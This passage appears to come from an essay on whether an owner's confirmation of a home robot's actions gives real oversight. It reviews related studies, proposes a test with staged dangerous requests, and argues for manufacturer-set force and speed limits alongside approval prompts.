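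These advantages are greatest when the owner is at home, makes a few decisions a day, and can see what the robot is about to do. They shrink when she is at work and answers prompts on her phone between meetings. If a robot is marketed as letting its owner leave the house, many of its prompts will reach her while she is away and busy.

### What researchers have tested

No published experiment seems to directly test whether owners who confirm a home robot's actions prevent harm, or whether others blame them when they fail to. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

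The headset experiment tested whether people can recognize a bad movement before it happens. Its participants were looking for collisions, so the results do not show how many an owner would notice after thousands of prompts.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) used a real robot, Spot, and gave participants a more realistic workload. They supervised Spot as it explored an outdoor area. They followed its progress on a map, decided whether to intervene when it sent an alert, and checked whether it had labeled objects correctly. But Spot asked for help when it might be stuck, and a bad response to such an alert mostly wastes time. An owner has to recognize when a robot that seems to be working well is about to do something harmful.

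*Exploring the Impact of Confirmation and Interaction During Human-Robot Collaboration* reports a video-based study, with more than 100 participants, of how a home robot should confirm its actions and how this affects trust. Trust matters for sales and comfort but is a poor measure of safety, because an owner may trust a robot more when it asks for confirmation and then read its requests less carefully.

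Qin and colleagues built a software layer that checks a robot's actions against rules and can call on a human. In 1,000 simulated trials, it blocked about 96 percent of unauthorized actions. However, the simulation generated the human approvals at random, and the researchers left tests with real people for later. Several systems in the study checked actions equally well beforehand, but only the one that also kept monitoring detected problems that arose after the action had begun, and it caught 61 percent of them. An owner's approval also comes before the action, so it would miss the same problems.

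A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could place robots in 100 homes for 50 days and mix in some staged requests that the robot would never carry out, such as putting a metal pan in the microwave. The share of staged requests that owners refused would measure their control, and comparing the first week with the last would show any approval fatigue. At the assumed rate of one harmful action in 10,000, the study would also produce about 100 real harmful requests, so the robots would need good automatic protection throughout. A second group of participants could read about an accident that an owner had approved and rate how much each party was to blame.

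### When confirmation would be real oversight

Without such a test, the earlier evidence suggests what an owner would need:

1. The robot can wait safely, and does nothing if she doesn't answer.
2. The request describes the likely consequence and, where the path matters, shows the planned movement.
3. Requests are rare enough that she still reads them.
4. She can refuse without losing the use of the robot, for example by asking for another route.
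5. Her approval lapses if the plan or the room changes.
6. The robot keeps a record of what it showed her and what it then did, and she can obtain it.

If a manufacturer meets these conditions, an owner who approves an obviously dangerous request deserves some of the blame. Otherwise, her approval is weak evidence that she had control. The conditions also have to hold for the people who buy the robot, including when they are tired. A manufacturer could check this by staging dangerous requests, and should stop counting confirmation as a safety measure if most owners approve them.

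The UN rules for cars already include a version of the first and fifth conditions. Under Regulation 171, a car that asks the driver to confirm a maneuver must not start it until the driver does. After that, the car may proceed only if its path is clear and the reason for the maneuver still exists. At 65 mph a car travels about 87 meters in three seconds, so the lane the driver checked may no longer be empty. Treating confirmation as necessary but not sufficient is a sensible model for robots.

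A robot's physical protections should work the same way whether or not anyone has approved the action. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) shows how approval and physical protections can be combined, in an experiment where a robot fed 11 people. The robot paused at each major planning stage until an experimenter confirmed that it could move towards the person. Its arm yielded to contact, and its software stopped the movement if the force exceeded 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object. Both the experimenter and the person eating also had an emergency stop button. If the experimenter approved a bad movement, the force limit would still protect the person's mouth.

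Speed limits are even simpler. A moving hand's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a hand moving at 0.5 meters per second has 1/256 of the energy it has at 8 meters per second. Slowing down also gives the robot more time to detect a person and stop. The manufacturer can set the limit once for every home, while an owner confirming the robot's actions would have to make the right decision 200 times a day.

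These limits restrict what robots can do. A robot that stopped at 3 newtons could offer someone a piece of fruit but could not lift a full pan, so the limit has to depend on the task. Limits on speed and force also don't cover every danger. 1X gives NEO a soft body and lists a low score on a standard measure of head injury, which is useful if the robot bumps into someone but not if it drops a knife.

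Manufacturers should make the robot refuse anything outside its limits, even if the owner approves it. They will be tempted to relax these protections because she has agreed to the action, much as Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking and relied on its operator. The robot could leave the pan of hot oil on the stove until it cools, which is safer than asking her and doesn't interrupt her dinner.
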